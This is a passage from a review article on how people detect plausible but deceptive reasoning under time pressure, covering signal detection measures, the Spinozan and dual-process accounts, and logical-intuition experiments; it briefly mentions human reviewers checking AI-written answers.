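# How well people detect plausible but deceptive reasoning under time pressure

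## The task and how performance on it is measured

Detecting deceptive reasoning means telling false statements and unsound arguments from true and sound ones when both look reasonable. Psychologists have studied this by asking people to pick out liars, judge whether a conclusion follows from its premises, or rate the accuracy of news headlines. In newer studies, people check answers written by AI systems. People make many of these judgments quickly in everyday life, and researchers disagree about how much time pressure reduces accuracy and why.

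Suppose a hospital reviewer has thirty seconds to accept or reject a short written argument for treating a patient. The writer argues that everyone with a certain liver disease has a raised level of a certain enzyme, and the patient's level is raised, so the patient has the disease. The writer adds that the standard drug is safe at the patient's age and weight, and concludes that treatment should begin today. The prose is clear and the facts about the drug are right. The error is inferring the disease from the enzyme level, since other conditions may also raise it and nothing in the text rules them out. In thirty seconds, the reviewer can read the argument once and perhaps reread one sentence, which may not be the one with the error.

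*FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat et al., 2025) collects long solutions to hard problems in medicine, mathematics, science, programming and the artificial language Lojban. Experts confirmed the correct solutions and marked the specific errors in the flawed ones. Earlier studies of overseeing AI systems mostly recorded whether a judge's verdict was right, and seldom whether the judge found the actual flaw. When only the verdict counts, a reviewer who rejects the liver argument because the dose looks high gets credit, even though she missed the bad inference and may well accept the next argument like it.

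### Lies, fallacies and honest errors

A bad paragraph of this sort can contain a lie, an honest error or a fallacy. It contains a lie if the writer knows that the enzyme level is normal but writes that it is raised, and an honest error if the writer misread the laboratory sheet. Even if the level really is raised, the argument is still fallacious, whatever the writer intended, because the premise gives the conclusion too little support.

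*The Definition of Lying and Deception* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2008) gives the traditional definition of lying as telling another person something one believes to be false, intending that person to believe it. The statement can turn out to be true. In Jean-Paul Sartre's story *The Wall*, the prisoner Pablo Ibbieta tells his interrogators that his comrade is hiding in the cemetery. He believes this is false, but they find the comrade there and arrest him. People can also deceive without lying. In another of the entry's examples, a man asks his girlfriend whether she has seen her ex this week. She had a date with the ex the night before, but she answers truthfully that he has had mononucleosis for two weeks.

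The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fallacies* starts with a working definition of a fallacy as an argument that "seems to be better than it really is". Some theorists also require intention. Douglas Walton, for example, at one point reserved the word for arguments used to deceive and called unintended ones blunders. The wider definition is more convenient for studying detection, because an argument reads the same whether or not it is meant to deceive.

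Lies, fallacies and errors present the reviewer with a similar decision. She must judge whether to rely on a fluent text, and wrongly accepting it may hurt someone. But she needs different evidence to detect each one. A reader with enough time and skill can often find a fallacy in the text without knowing anything about the author. A misread laboratory sheet leaves no trace in the reasoning, so the reviewer needs the sheet itself, or enough medical knowledge to doubt the number. Checking the sheet would expose a lie too, but a lie may also come with a cue, an observable feature of the message or speaker that may differ between lies and truths, such as a hesitation or a missing detail. Someone who is honestly mistaken has nothing to hide and so gives no cue of that kind.

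Whether a speaker is lying and whether what he says is correct can also have different answers. An interrogator who decided that Ibbieta was lying would have been right that he meant to deceive, but wrong to conclude that his statement about the cemetery was false. So a finding about lie detection does not automatically apply to the liver argument. The same caution applies to truth bias, the tendency to judge more messages honest than are honest. Lie-detection researchers use the term for a readiness to believe speakers, which need not match a reader's readiness to accept inferences.

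### What makes a bad argument plausible

Plausibility depends on both the item and the reader. An item is plausible to a reader if nothing in it prompts them to reject it on a first reading. The liver argument may be plausible to a tired administrator but probably is not to a liver specialist.

Some theorists object to making "seems good" part of the definition of a fallacy, because the same argument would then be a fallacy for a reader it fools but not for a reader who sees through it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that Frans van Eemeren and Rob Grootendorst would leave appearances to psychology. This is a fair objection to a definition in logic, but it doesn't rule out an experiment, because the variation between readers is part of what researchers want to measure.

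An argument can seem plausible because the writer knows more than the reader and presents only what favours it. It can also seem plausible because its conclusion is believable, and the tendency to judge an argument valid for that reason is called belief bias. *How to activate intuitive and reflective thinking in behavior research* (Isler and Yilmaz, 2022) used a standard puzzle of this type: all living things need water, and roses need water; does it follow that roses are living things? It does not, although roses are alive. The flaw is obvious if roses are replaced with steam engines, which need water but are not alive. The liver argument has the same form, and a reviewer who already suspects liver disease may accept it because the conclusion is believable.

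In experiments, plausibility depends on the choice of items. Sultan, Tump and colleagues (2022), in *Time pressure reduces misinformation discrimination ability but does not alter response bias*, started with 225 headlines that other people had already judged. They removed those that a large majority had got right or wrong, and later dropped headlines that many people recognised. Without a filter like this, an experiment may mostly measure how people handle easy cases.

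### Reading time, answering time and cognitive load

Time pressure is a limit on how long a person may take to read or to answer. Researchers often discuss both kinds together with cognitive load, which does not require a time limit.

Shevchenko, Buchanan and Reips (2026) limited reading time in *AI-supported real-time news evaluation reveals effects of time constraint on misinformation discernment*. They sent news items to the phones of 110 students over two weeks. On randomly chosen occasions the text disappeared after seven seconds, and the students could then take as long as they liked to rate its accuracy. A limit like this can keep a reader from reaching the flawed step in an argument. It also makes the reader rely on memory, because the item stayed on the screen next to the questions only in the unhurried condition.

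Sultan and colleagues gave their American participants six seconds to call a headline accurate or inaccurate while a countdown ran on the screen. The headline appeared along with the question, so the six seconds covered both reading and deciding. The limit was also fairly mild, since people in a pilot study without a time limit had taken a median of 6.9 seconds. A purer test would start the countdown only after people had read the headline at their own pace.

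Cognitive load is a second task that occupies attention during the judgement. Puebla, Ferrer-Urbina and colleagues (2026), in *Cognitive load and individual differences as drivers of health-related misinformation*, had 634 people in Chile, most of them students, judge 32 headlines about COVID-19. For half of the headlines, participants held a five-digit number in mind while judging and recalled it afterwards; for the other half, they recalled the number before the headline appeared. Under load they remembered fewer digits (4.2 on average, against 4.9) and took longer over each headline (8.7 seconds, against 8.0). There was no deadline, so they may have partly made up for the divided attention by taking more time, which people facing a countdown could not do.

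Some experiments combine time pressure with cognitive load. Sultan and colleagues describe earlier work by Bago and colleagues in which people first judged headlines within seven seconds and under load, then revised their answers with neither restriction. The revised answers were more accurate, but this design cannot separate the effect of extra time from the effect of freed attention.

These manipulations are usually grouped together because of a theory that there are two kinds of thinking. Evans and Stanovich (2013) defend a version of this theory in *Dual-Process Theories of Higher Cognition*. In their version, intuitive processing (Type 1) runs automatically and does not need working memory, the small store in which a person holds information while using it. Deliberate processing (Type 2) depends on working memory and lets a person suppose things that may not be so, for example that the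 patient has some other illness which also raises the enzyme. Intuition produces a default answer, which deliberation may or may not change. Intuitive processing is usually fast, but speed does not define it, and Evans and Stanovich warn against inferring that an answer was intuitive because it was fast. They also reject the idea that bias always comes from intuition and correct answers always come from deliberation. Critics such as Arie Kruglanski and Gerd Gigerenzer doubt that there are two kinds of process.

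Isler and Yilmaz tested whether deadlines and memory tasks push people towards intuition, using 3,667 online participants. Each participant answered five questions that have a tempting wrong answer, including the one about roses. People in the control groups got 2.24 right on average. Asking people to answer within ten seconds lowered the score by about 0.4 of a standard deviation, and asking them to answer within five lowered it by nearly 0.5. Having them remember the positions of four dots in a small grid lowered it by only about 0.2. The time limits were loose in practice, since people with a five-second limit took a median of seven seconds.

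The kinds of mistake people make matter as well as the number. In one question, a bat and a ball cost £1.10 together, and the bat costs £1 more than the ball. The intuitive answer is that the ball costs 10 pence, but it costs 5. An answer such as 9 pence is an ordinary mistake. Both time limits produced more of both kinds of error, so some of a deadline's effect is an increase in ordinary mistakes, which a theory of intuition does not have to explain.

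### Discrimination and the acceptance threshold

A judge who must say yes or no can make two kinds of error. False acceptance means accepting a false, unsound or incorrect item, and false rejection means rejecting a good one. Signal detection theory separates two reasons for these errors.

The measures assume that each argument leaves the reviewer with an impression of soundness, from weak to strong. Sound arguments leave stronger impressions on average, but some unsound arguments leave stronger impressions than some sound ones. The reviewer accepts any argument whose impression is above a cut-off. Discrimination, d′, is the distance between the average impressions from sound and unsound arguments, in standard deviations. The acceptance threshold, c, is the position of the cut-off relative to the midpoint between those averages.

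Nobody can observe the impressions, but two proportions are enough to estimate both quantities. Let H be the share of sound items that a judge accepts and F the share of unsound items that the judge accepts. Then:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −(z(H) + z(F)) / 2

The function z converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve, so 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 16% becomes about −1. A d′ of zero means the judge cannot tell sound reasoning from unsound. If c is negative, the judge leans towards accepting, and if it is positive, towards rejecting.

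A hypothetical reviewer, Ann, accepts 80% of sound arguments and 40% of unsound ones. The z-values are 0.842 and −0.253, so her d′ is 0.842 + 0.253, or about 1.10, and her c is −(0.842 − 0.253)/2, or about −0.29. Ben accepts 60% and 20%. His z-values are 0.253 and −0.842, which give the same d′ and a c of +0.29. Ben is as good as Ann at telling sound arguments from unsound ones, but he needs more convincing to accept one. Cal accepts 75% and 45%, which gives a d′ of about 0.80 and a c of −0.27. He is about as ready as Ann to accept an argument, but worse at telling the two kinds apart. The table adds a fourth reviewer, Dee, and gives the percentage of arguments each reviewer would judge correctly if half were sound.

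| Reviewer | Sound items accepted | Unsound items accepted | Correct | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 80% | 40% | 70% | 1.10 | −0.29 |
| Ben | 60% | 20% | 70% | 1.10 | +0.29 |
| Cal | 75% | 45% | 65% | 0.80 | −0.27 |
| Dee | 92% | 62% | 65% | 1.10 | −0.86 |

Ann and Ben have the same percentage correct, but Ann accepts twice as many bad arguments and Ben rejects twice as many good ones. In a hospital, that is a large difference. Now suppose that Ann has to work faster and her score drops from 70% to 65%. She may have become like Cal, who has lost some of his ability to tell good arguments from bad, or like Dee, who can tell them apart as well as Ann ever did but has become less strict about what she accepts. Dee could get back to 70% just by being stricter. Cal is already close to the best score he can get, and being stricter would only trade one kind of error for the other. The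 best-known figure in lie-detection research, an average of about 54% correct, also fails to separate ability from strictness.

Truth bias is related to c but differs from it. When half the items are sound, Ann accepts 60% of all items, which is too many. If 90% were sound, she would accept 76%, which is too few, but her c would be the same.

The formulas for d′ and c assume that impressions of sound and unsound items follow normal curves with equal spread. Puebla and colleagues point out that researchers need confidence ratings to check this, because true-or-false answers alone can't test it. A judge who accepts every sound item has no finite z-value, so researchers adjust the proportion to slightly below 100%. Short tests also give much less reliable scores for individuals than for averages over hundreds of people. When Puebla and colleagues scored the odd-numbered and even-numbered headlines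 separately, people's two d′ values correlated at only 0.40 and their two c values at 0.21.

Puebla and colleagues' main comparison also shows how easy items can make an effect harder to detect. Average d′ was 2.76 under load and 2.78 without it, and c was also nearly unchanged (0.05 against 0.07). But an unbiased judge with a d′ of 2.8 gets about 92% of items right. The headlines fooled few people even without load, so the digit task could do little to make their judgments worse. The researchers decline to conclude that load has no effect.

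### The rival views

Psychologists have defended at least five views that bear on how a shortage of time affects a reviewer like Ann. The first is that people accept a statement in the course of understanding it and check it only afterwards, if they have time. The second is that quick judgement has some logic of its own, so a bad inference can feel wrong before anyone has worked out why. The third, which is about lies, is that people pick up cues by intuition and then reason themselves out of trusting them. Its main opponents hold a fourth view, that lies leave very little evidence to find, so extra time can hardly help. The fifth and most optimistic is that people may be careless about their own arguments but are good at judging other people's.

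## The view that people accept first and check only when time allows

René Descartes thought that people can understand a statement without believing or disbelieving it, and then decide whether it is true. Baruch Spinoza thought that understanding a statement already means believing it, and that people can only reject it afterwards. Gilbert, Krull and Malone (1990), in *Unbelieving the Unbelievable*, developed Spinoza's view into a psychological theory, now known as the Spinozan account. If this account is right, a reviewer with thirty seconds for the liver argument has accepted it by the time she understands it, and has only the remaining seconds to change her mind.

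### The case for automatic acceptance

The theory starts from the idea that people believe what they see before they check it. A driver who sees a dog lying in the road swerves without first considering whether the dog is really there. A driver in the desert who sees what looks like oil on the road believes it is oil, and only then works out that it is a mirage. An animal that checked everything it saw before believing it would probably not survive long. Gilbert and colleagues suggest that the system for understanding language may have evolved from the one for perception, in which case people would believe a sentence on reading it, much as they believe what they see. They think most people's impression that they can consider an odd claim neutrally may be an illusion.

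On this view, rejecting a claim is a separate step that takes time and effort. Gilbert and colleagues compare the mind to a library of several million books, few of them fiction. The librarians could put a red label on every novel and a blue label on everything else. Labeling only the novels would be far less work, but a new novel that nobody had read yet would look like nonfiction. On their theory, the mind uses the second system, marking false ideas as false and treating every unmarked idea as true. This would explain why people usually take longer to judge a simple false statement than a simple true one.

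On this view, haste and distraction should impair people's judgments of false statements but not of true ones. People who are interrupted before they can mark a statement as false will go on believing it, while true statements need no mark. If Descartes were right, people would have to mark both kinds, and an interruption would impair both judgments. Both theories predict the same verdicts when people have enough time, so the experiments have to interrupt them to tell the theories apart.

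### Experiments with interrupted readers

Gilbert and colleagues told 35 students that they would be learning Hopi words, which were in fact invented. A statement such as "A twyrin is a doctor" stayed on the screen for eight seconds, and after a pause the word "true" or "false" appeared for three seconds. On some trials, a tone interrupted the students three-quarters of a second after that word appeared, and they had to press a button as fast as they could. Later they saw each statement again as a question and answered true, false, no information or never seen. They correctly identified 55% of the true statements and 55% of the false ones when they hadn't been interrupted. Accuracy on interrupted statements was 58% for true ones but only 35% for false ones. The students also called 33% of the interrupted false statements true, compared with 21% of the uninterrupted ones.

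This is the asymmetry that the theory requires, but it rests on few answers. Each student saw only two interrupted false statements, so the 35% comes from about seventy answers. The rise in false statements called true fell just short of statistical significance (p = .067) and accounts for only 12 of the 20 points lost. The other 8 went to responses other than "true", although people who still believed the statements should have called them true. Street (2013) reran the experiment in a doctoral thesis, *Lie Detection*, and found that people forgot having seen interrupted false statements more often than any other kind. Gilbert and colleagues had looked for forgetting and found almost none (9% of interrupted statements and 8% of the others), but they counted true and false statements together.

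In a second experiment, Gilbert and colleagues tested whether a warning helps. Women watched clips of smiling men and learned, either before or after each clip, whether the smile was sincere. Interruptions cut correct answers about false smiles from 65% to 35% but changed those about sincere smiles little (60% without an interruption, 65% with one). Knowing in advance that a smile was false made no difference, and the researchers took this as a sign that people cannot choose to start from disbelief. But they analysed results from only 18 women, each of whom saw one interrupted false smile with the warning and one without it, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate benefit.

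The figures also fit a simpler explanation, which is that the women forgot the labels and guessed. After an interruption, they called 65% of the sincere smiles sincere and 65% of the false ones sincere too, so their ability to tell the two apart (d′) fell from about 0.64 to zero. Guessing "sincere" about two times in three would produce the same scores, even if the women had never believed a false smile was sincere.

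In the third experiment, which involved no interruption, students learned twenty facts about an imaginary animal, the glark, and then judged statements about it. About ten seconds before some of these judgements, they speed-read the same statement without judging it. Speed-reading raised their accuracy on true statements from 91.6% to 95.9% and lowered it on false ones from 83.1% to 75.5%. Based on these averages, speed-reading hardly changed students' ability to tell true statements from false ones (d′ was 2.3 without it and 2.4 with it), but it made them readier to accept a statement (the acceptance threshold fell from −0.21 to −0.52).

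Familiarity might also explain this, since people tend to find a statement truer when they have seen it before. Gilbert and colleagues reply that students who had judged a false statement the first time, instead of only reading it, did better the second time. That rules out repetition as the only explanation, though these students could also have remembered their earlier answer.

The best-known evidence comes from *You Can't Not Believe Everything You Read* (Gilbert, Tafarodi and Malone, 1993). Participants read two crime reports that crawled across a screen, with true statements in black and false ones in red. The false statements made the crime sound worse in one report (for example, "The robber had a gun", quoted in Marsh and Yang, 2017) and milder in the other. Half of the participants also had to watch a stream of digits and press a button whenever a 5 appeared. Everyone then recommended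 a prison term of up to twenty years.

Readers without the digit task recommended 6.03 years in prison when the false statements excused the crime and 7.03 when they made it seem worse. Readers with the digit task recommended 5.83 years when the false statements excused the crime and nearly twice that when they made it seem worse. Readers with the task also misremembered more of the false statements as true, but they remembered the true statements as well as the other readers did. In another of the experiments, people read false information about a college student under time pressure, and it affected how much they liked the student.

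A prison sentence nearly twice as long is a large effect on an important decision. Still, the readers did not have to detect anything, because the false statements were colour-coded. Participants in the experiments with Hopi words and smiles were also told which items were false. These experiments mainly concern whether people who have learned that something is false manage to act on it. The reviewer of the liver argument has a harder job, because the bad inference is not marked and the reviewer has to find it.

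### The same idea applied to arguments

Psychologists who study reasoning have a similar theory about arguments, the version of dual-process theory that Evans and Stanovich defend and that Daniel Kahneman made widely known. They call it the default-interventionist account, after the intuitive default and the deliberation that may change it. They often test it with syllogisms, short arguments in which two premises about categories lead to a conclusion. Here is one that is believable but invalid:

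All the nurses on this ward are vaccinated.
Some vaccinated people are women.
Therefore, some of the nurses on this ward are women.

The conclusion is probably true, since most nurses are women. A reader who compares it with what she knows quickly agrees, without using the premises. To find the flaw, she has to think of a situation in which the premises are true and the conclusion is false. For example, all the nurses on the ward could be vaccinated men, while the vaccinated women all work elsewhere. Both premises would then be true and the conclusion false, so the argument is invalid. To find such a case, the reader has to keep both premises in mind, ignore what she knows about real wards, and set aside her initial agreement. If time runs out before she finds one, she accepts the argument.

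If "astronauts" replaces "women", her quick comparison with what she knows leads her to answer no. This is correct, although she still has not examined the logic.

Unlike Gilbert's account, the default-interventionist account doesn't hold that the default is always acceptance. *Individual Differences in Rational Thinking Time* (De Neys and Dieussaert, 2005) used this syllogism: all mammals can walk, whales are mammals, so whales can walk. The argument is valid because the conclusion follows from the premises, even though the first premise is false. But a hurried reader will tend to reject it. On the default-interventionist account, haste should lead people to accept more unsound arguments with believable conclusions and reject more sound arguments with unbelievable ones.

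Evans and Curtis-Holmes tested this in 2005 by making people respond to syllogisms within ten seconds. Under the deadline, people showed substantially more belief bias and gave substantially fewer logically correct answers. The restriction was modest, since De Neys and Dieussaert's students, who had no time limit, took about thirteen seconds for each of their syllogisms.

De Neys and Dieussaert gave 199 students a test of working memory and eight syllogisms, which they could solve without being hurried. In half of the syllogisms, logic and belief pointed to different answers. The students got an average of 2.59 of these four right, compared with 3.54 of the four in which logic and belief agreed. When logic and belief conflicted, students with more working memory were more often right (a correlation of 0.24) and took longer (0.20). When they agreed, working memory wasn't reliably related to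 either accuracy or time. This fits the idea that overcoming a belief-based answer takes time and working memory, but the correlations are small, and the larger one accounts for only about 6% of the variation in scores.

When students with high working memory got a conflicting syllogism wrong, they had spent about two seconds longer on it than on the easy ones they got right. They seem to have noticed a problem but failed to solve it. Students with low working memory showed no such delay.

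A more direct test occupies working memory while people reason. De Neys did this in 2006 by having people remember a pattern of dots while they solved syllogisms. The memory task reduced correct answers when logic and belief conflicted, but not when they agreed. The reduction was about the same for people with high and low working memory. Because the experiment varied memory load within the task, it supports the account better than the correlations do.

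### Does understanding a statement mean believing it?

Chris Street and his collaborators make the most direct objection to Gilbert's theory. In Gilbert's experiment with the smiling men, people had to answer either "true" or "false", so anyone who didn't know had to guess. Because most people know that others usually tell the truth, a sensible guess will usually be "true", and a run of such guesses will look like automatic belief.

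Street and Richardson (2015), in *Descartes Versus Spinoza*, tested this by recording judgements as they developed. People had to give an answer as soon as a speaker began and update it whenever they changed their minds. When the only choices were truth and lie, people leaned towards truth at first, as Gilbert would expect. When they could also answer "unsure", the early lean disappeared. On Gilbert's theory, the extra option should have made no difference, because people would already believe the speaker.

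A defender could reply that these people could give their full attention and may have started checking at once. So Street and Kingstone (2016), in *Aligning Spinoza with Descartes*, used Gilbert's method. They showed 82 students silent eight-second clips of people talking, each followed by the word "Lie" or "Truth". A tone interrupted some trials. The students later saw a photograph of each speaker and had to recall the label. Those who had to choose between lie and truth answered "truth" 56% of the time for interrupted trials and 47% for the others. For those who could also answer "unsure", the figures were 51% and 48%, excluding "unsure" answers.

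The remaining three-point gap was in the direction Gilbert predicted but was not statistically significant, whereas the difference between the two groups was. People who press "unsure" may still believe the statement at some level they cannot report. Street and Kingstone answer that Gilbert's evidence also consists of button presses, so anyone who dismisses their result on this ground has to dismiss his too. That seems right, though it doesn't settle whether people hold such hidden beliefs.

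Guessing also explains the results of the closest later replication of the Hopi experiment. As Lisa Fazio describes in the Psychonomic Society's *How do we decide what's true or false?*, Nadarevic and Erdfelder taught people invented vocabulary in a 2019 study and interrupted some of them. As Gilbert had found, interruption made people worse at identifying false translations but had no effect on true ones. They then fitted a statistical model that separates memory for the statement, memory for its label, and guessing. According to the model, interruption had damaged memory for the "true" labels but not the "false" ones, the reverse of what Gilbert's theory predicts. Interrupted people had also guessed "true" more often, which hid the damage.

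Gilbert and colleagues had anticipated an objection about guessing. They noted that their students did not hesitate longer over interrupted statements, as unsure people should, and that when students wrongly claimed to have seen a new statement, they called it false more often than true (8% versus 3%). These checks are reasonable, but people can guess quickly, and they may guess differently about a statement they have never seen than about one whose label they have forgotten. The later experiments test this better because participants could report their uncertainty or researchers estimated guessing directly.

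### Does disbelief take extra effort?

In Gilbert's library analogy, leaving true books unmarked saves labour. Hasson, Simmons and Todorov pointed out in 2005 that the value of marking a statement false depends on what else its falsehood tells the reader. A reader who learns that "Amy is liberal" is false can infer that Amy is conservative and remember that instead. Learning that "A twyrin is a doctor" is false tells the reader almost nothing, because a twyrin could be anything else. With statements of the first kind, interrupted readers no longer misremember false statements as true more often than the reverse.

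Most of the statements Gilbert used in 1990 were of the uninformative kind. Nadarevic and Erdfelder used obscure trivia and asked people to imagine preparing for a quiz, so that both the right and the wrong answers would be useful to know. Their result was different: interruption harmed memory for both "true" and "false" labels, as Descartes would have expected. They conclude that people can mark statements as true or false and do so when the information seems useful. In the liver argument, a reader who learns that the enzyme level is not raised has learned something useful, so she may have no special difficulty remembering it.

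Whether people accept a false claim also depends on what they already know. Richter, Schroeder and Wöhrmann (2009) noted in *You Don't Have to Believe Everything You Read* that most of the support for Gilbert's theory came from made-up facts, which nobody could know anything about beforehand. But people quickly recognise "soft soap is edible" as false, even while distracted. In some experiments, people read a sentence and then have to give a positive response in an unrelated task. A false sentence interferes with the response, which suggests that people have begun to reject the sentence without trying to. These findings limit Gilbert's theory most where the reader knows the subject. An administrator who knows nothing about liver enzymes is in much the same position as a student learning made-up facts about twyrins.

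### Do haste and distraction cause the errors?

In *The Power of the Truth Bias*, Pantazi, Kissine and Klein (2018) repeated the crime-report study and found that false statements influenced people's judgments even without distraction. In their first experiment, 74 students listened to two reports in which one speaker gave only true statements and another gave only false ones. Half of the students also had to count forms of the French verb *avoir*. Everyone knew which speaker to ignore, but they still judged the offender more harshly when the false statements made the crime sound worse, by 0.57 of a standard deviation without the counting task and 0.48 with it. Counting worsened their memory for all kinds of statement, not just the false ones. Pantazi and colleagues calculated that the effect of distraction in the 1993 study was so large that twelve participants should have been enough to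 find it again.

Their second experiment followed the original more closely, with coloured text and a search for the digit 5. The false statements again affected the judgements of both groups, by 1.35 standard deviations with the digit task and 1.00 without it. The difference between the groups was not significant, but it went in the direction Gilbert would predict, and there were only 43 students. The distracted students responded correctly on just 18% of the digit trials, so some may have given up on the task. This experiment alone would not overturn the 1993 finding, but together the two experiments make it hard to believe that distraction generally has an effect as large as the one originally reported.

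Pantazi and colleagues think the problem arises after people have understood a statement, when they remember what it said but forget that it was false. This would explain why full attention did not protect people, and why false statements were harder to discount in a connected story than in a set of separate statements, each with its own label. When students read the same kind of material as separate statements, they were no more likely to mistake false for true than true for false. A reviewer who spots a wrong number in the middle of a fluent argument may also have trouble discounting it, even if she has plenty of time.

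Deadlines also do not always increase belief bias when people judge arguments. *Reasoning under time pressure* (Evans, Handley and Bacon, 2009) reports two experiments on conditional arguments, which start from an "if" statement. An example is "If a city raises its parking charges, more people will drive. This city has raised its charges, so more people will drive." People are less willing to draw the conclusion when they disbelieve the "if" statement, although the inference is valid. Making people work faster did not increase this effect, but it considerably reduced the number of inferences they drew. If people accept by default and need time to reject, hurried people should have drawn more inferences.

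One possible reason is that extra time cannot remove a bias that people don't know how to control. In the first of these experiments, telling people to assume that the premises were true did not reduce the effect of belief. If people didn't correct for their beliefs even when they had time, a deadline could not increase the bias by preventing correction. With syllogisms, people apparently do correct for their beliefs to some extent, so a deadline can make their reasoning worse.

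Other findings cast doubt on the idea that belief-based answers come first and take no effort. *A diffusion model analysis of belief bias* (Schubert, Ferreira and colleagues, 2021) reviews several of them. Newman, Gibb and Thompson reported in 2017 that extra time can lead people to rely more on their beliefs, and that people can judge the validity of arguments made up of nonsense words under a tight time limit. Howarth, Handley and Walsh found in 2016 that a demanding second task made people worse at judging both whether conclusions were valid and whether they were believable. If comparing a conclusion with one's beliefs took no effort, the second task should not have affected judgements of believability. Such findings have led some psychologists to propose that logic and belief can both produce quick intuitions.

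### What remains of the two accounts

Gilbert's claim that understanding always includes believing does not fit the later evidence well. His practical prediction, that people short of time will accept more bad arguments, is more plausible because a reviewer often has to say yes or no. If she has not finished checking and expects most arguments to be sound, she will guess that this one is too. Street's theory also predicts this, but the two theories differ on whether an "unsure" button would help. It would be useless if Gilbert is right, because she would already believe the argument, whereas Street's theory implies that she would use it for some of the bad arguments she would otherwise have accepted.

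A reviewer's expectations should also matter. Street and Kingstone point out that police officers tend to judge suspects' statements to be lies, and a reviewer who expected mostly bad arguments might reject more of them when hurried. Gilbert's theory doesn't allow for this, because on his view people initially believe every claim, regardless of their expectations.

Results with syllogisms still support the default-interventionist account, but results with conditional arguments give reason not to extend it to every kind of reasoning. Where the account applies, the reviewer's errors should depend on how believable she finds the conclusion. She would be quick to accept the liver argument if she already suspected liver disease. If the same page gave a good argument for a disease she had never seen in a patient of that age, she would be more likely to reject the argument with thirty seconds to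 decide than with ten minutes.

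## The view that quick judgements already register bad logic

On the default-interventionist account, a hurried reader answers from belief because working out the logic takes longer. Other psychologists, most prominently Wim De Neys, think people often have logical intuitions, meaning they can sense quickly, and with little working memory, whether a conclusion follows. If they are right, hurrying a reviewer should do less damage than the default-interventionist account suggests.

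### Asking for two answers

Correct answers to tricky reasoning problems usually take longer than incorrect ones, and deadlines make people less accurate. But Bago and De Neys (2017) point out in *Fast logic?* that neither finding shows that people who answer correctly first thought of the wrong answer. Those people may have started deliberating at once and never considered it.

Researchers test this with the two-response method, in which people answer every problem twice. They begin with the first answer that comes to mind. To prevent deliberation at this stage, researchers set a short deadline, make people hold something in memory while answering, or do both. People then see the same problem again and can think for as long as they like before giving a final answer.

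The method needs problems with a tempting wrong answer. In one example from Bago and De Neys, a thousand people attend an event. Nearly all are IT technicians, but five are professional boxers. Participants know only that one attendee is "strong" and must judge whether that person is more likely to be a boxer or a technician. The stereotype suggests a boxer, but the group sizes make a technician more likely. Researchers usually call this a base-rate problem, though "group-size problem" avoids confusion with the share of bad items in a stream.

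Someone who answers such a problem twice can be wrong both times, right both times, or switch from one to the other. On the default-interventionist account, almost everyone should answer wrongly at first, and some should then correct themselves.

Bago and De Neys ran four experiments with group-size problems and syllogisms. In the first, they only asked for quick answers. They added a strict deadline in the second, a memory load in the third, and both in the fourth. People often gave the correct answer first, quickly and confidently, and the results hardly varied across the four experiments. If correct first answers had depended on deliberation, each added restriction should have made them rarer.

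In a 2023 review, *Advancing theorizing about fast-and-slow thinking*, De Neys reports that later studies found the same pattern with other puzzles, including the bat and the ball. People whose final answer was right had usually been right the first time, though some had corrected a wrong answer. De Neys also cites one of the largest studies of reasoning bias, in which Lawson, Larrick and Soll restricted deliberation on a wide range of classic problems. Accuracy fell from 62% to 52%, so people still solved most of the problems they would have solved without the restrictions.

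No deadline can completely rule out deliberation. De Neys concedes that dual-process theory doesn't say how many seconds deliberation needs, so a defender of the older account can always reply that the deadline allowed too much time. He answers that shorter deadlines and heavier memory loads typically leave the results unchanged. That makes hidden deliberation a less likely explanation.

In a later study, Bago and De Neys asked people to justify both their first and final answers. People could usually explain a correct answer they had given after time to think, but they often struggled to explain a correct first answer. Similarly, a reviewer might correctly reject the liver argument in a few seconds but be unable to tell the doctor who wrote it which inference is bad.

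### Evidence that people sense a conflict

People who get these problems wrong often seem to notice that something is wrong. Researchers test this by comparing problems in which logic and belief disagree with problems in which they agree. They would agree, for example, if there were 995 boxers and five technicians at the event, because both the stereotype and the numbers would suggest a boxer. De Neys reports that people who give the tempting wrong answer are typically slower and less confident than people solving the version without a conflict. The difference remains under deadlines and memory load, although some studies have not found it.

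In 2011, Simon Handley and colleagues introduced a stricter test that asked people to ignore the logic and judge only whether a conclusion was believable. People were slower and made more mistakes when the conclusion's believability conflicted with its validity. If working out the logic were slow and optional, it should not have interfered with a task that didn't require it.

In *Do Smart People Have Better Intuitions?*, Thompson, Pennycook and colleagues (2018) used this test to find out whose intuitions follow logic. They gave 112 students 64 short arguments, each with a cue to answer by logic or by belief, and combined measures of intelligence, numeracy and thinking style into one ability score. When logic and belief disagreed, the lowest-scoring quarter of students did better at judging belief than logic, while higher-scoring students did the reverse. For the higher scorers, the logical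 answer seems to have come to mind first, so that they had to hold it back to answer from belief.

A second experiment, with 224 students and group-size problems, found the same pattern with and without a five-second deadline for answering. Students had already spent fifteen seconds reading the parts of the problem, but they didn't yet know whether to answer from the statistics or from belief. On a scale where 100 meant full agreement with the instructed answer, students with the deadline averaged 71 and those without it averaged 75. The deadline lowered scores no more when statistics and belief led to different answers than when they led to the same one, although it should have under the default-interventionist account.

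The average for hurried answers leaves out the 27% that came too late. A reviewer who runs out of time still has to do something with the argument, so the four-point drop probably underestimates the effect of time pressure on her. It may also be much easier to notice a contradiction than to notice that premises give too little support. In the first experiment, the premises of every invalid argument ruled out its conclusion. For example, if all cannons are "pooblings" and no pooblings are weapons, it cannot be true that some cannons are weapons. The premises of the liver argument leave its conclusion open, since the patient may well have the disease.

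The group sizes in these problems were extreme too, such as 997 against 3, and people might sense ratios like that but not subtler ones. Zhu, Lu and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Exploring Logical Intuition in Base-Rate Problems Using the Instructional Manipulation Paradigm*, using shorter problems in three experiments. With extreme ratios, 45 participants averaged 83 out of 100 when the stereotype and the numbers agreed and 61 when they conflicted. Participants were also slower (7.6 seconds, against 6.1) and less confident when the two conflicted. With ratios of about 700 to 300, the averages for 41 participants were 67 and 57. The conflict affected judgements of both belief and probability, and did so again with groups as small as 70 and 30.

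So the effect does not depend on extreme ratios, although it was smaller with moderate ones. But Zhu and colleagues set no deadline, and six or seven seconds is long enough for some deliberation. Their averages don't show whether people weigh the stereotype against the numbers or choose one and ignore the other. Beucler, Purcell and colleagues (2025), in *Computational Modeling of Heuristic and Base-rate Integration in Reasoning*, use computational models to study how the two combine.

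### De Neys's model of competing intuitions

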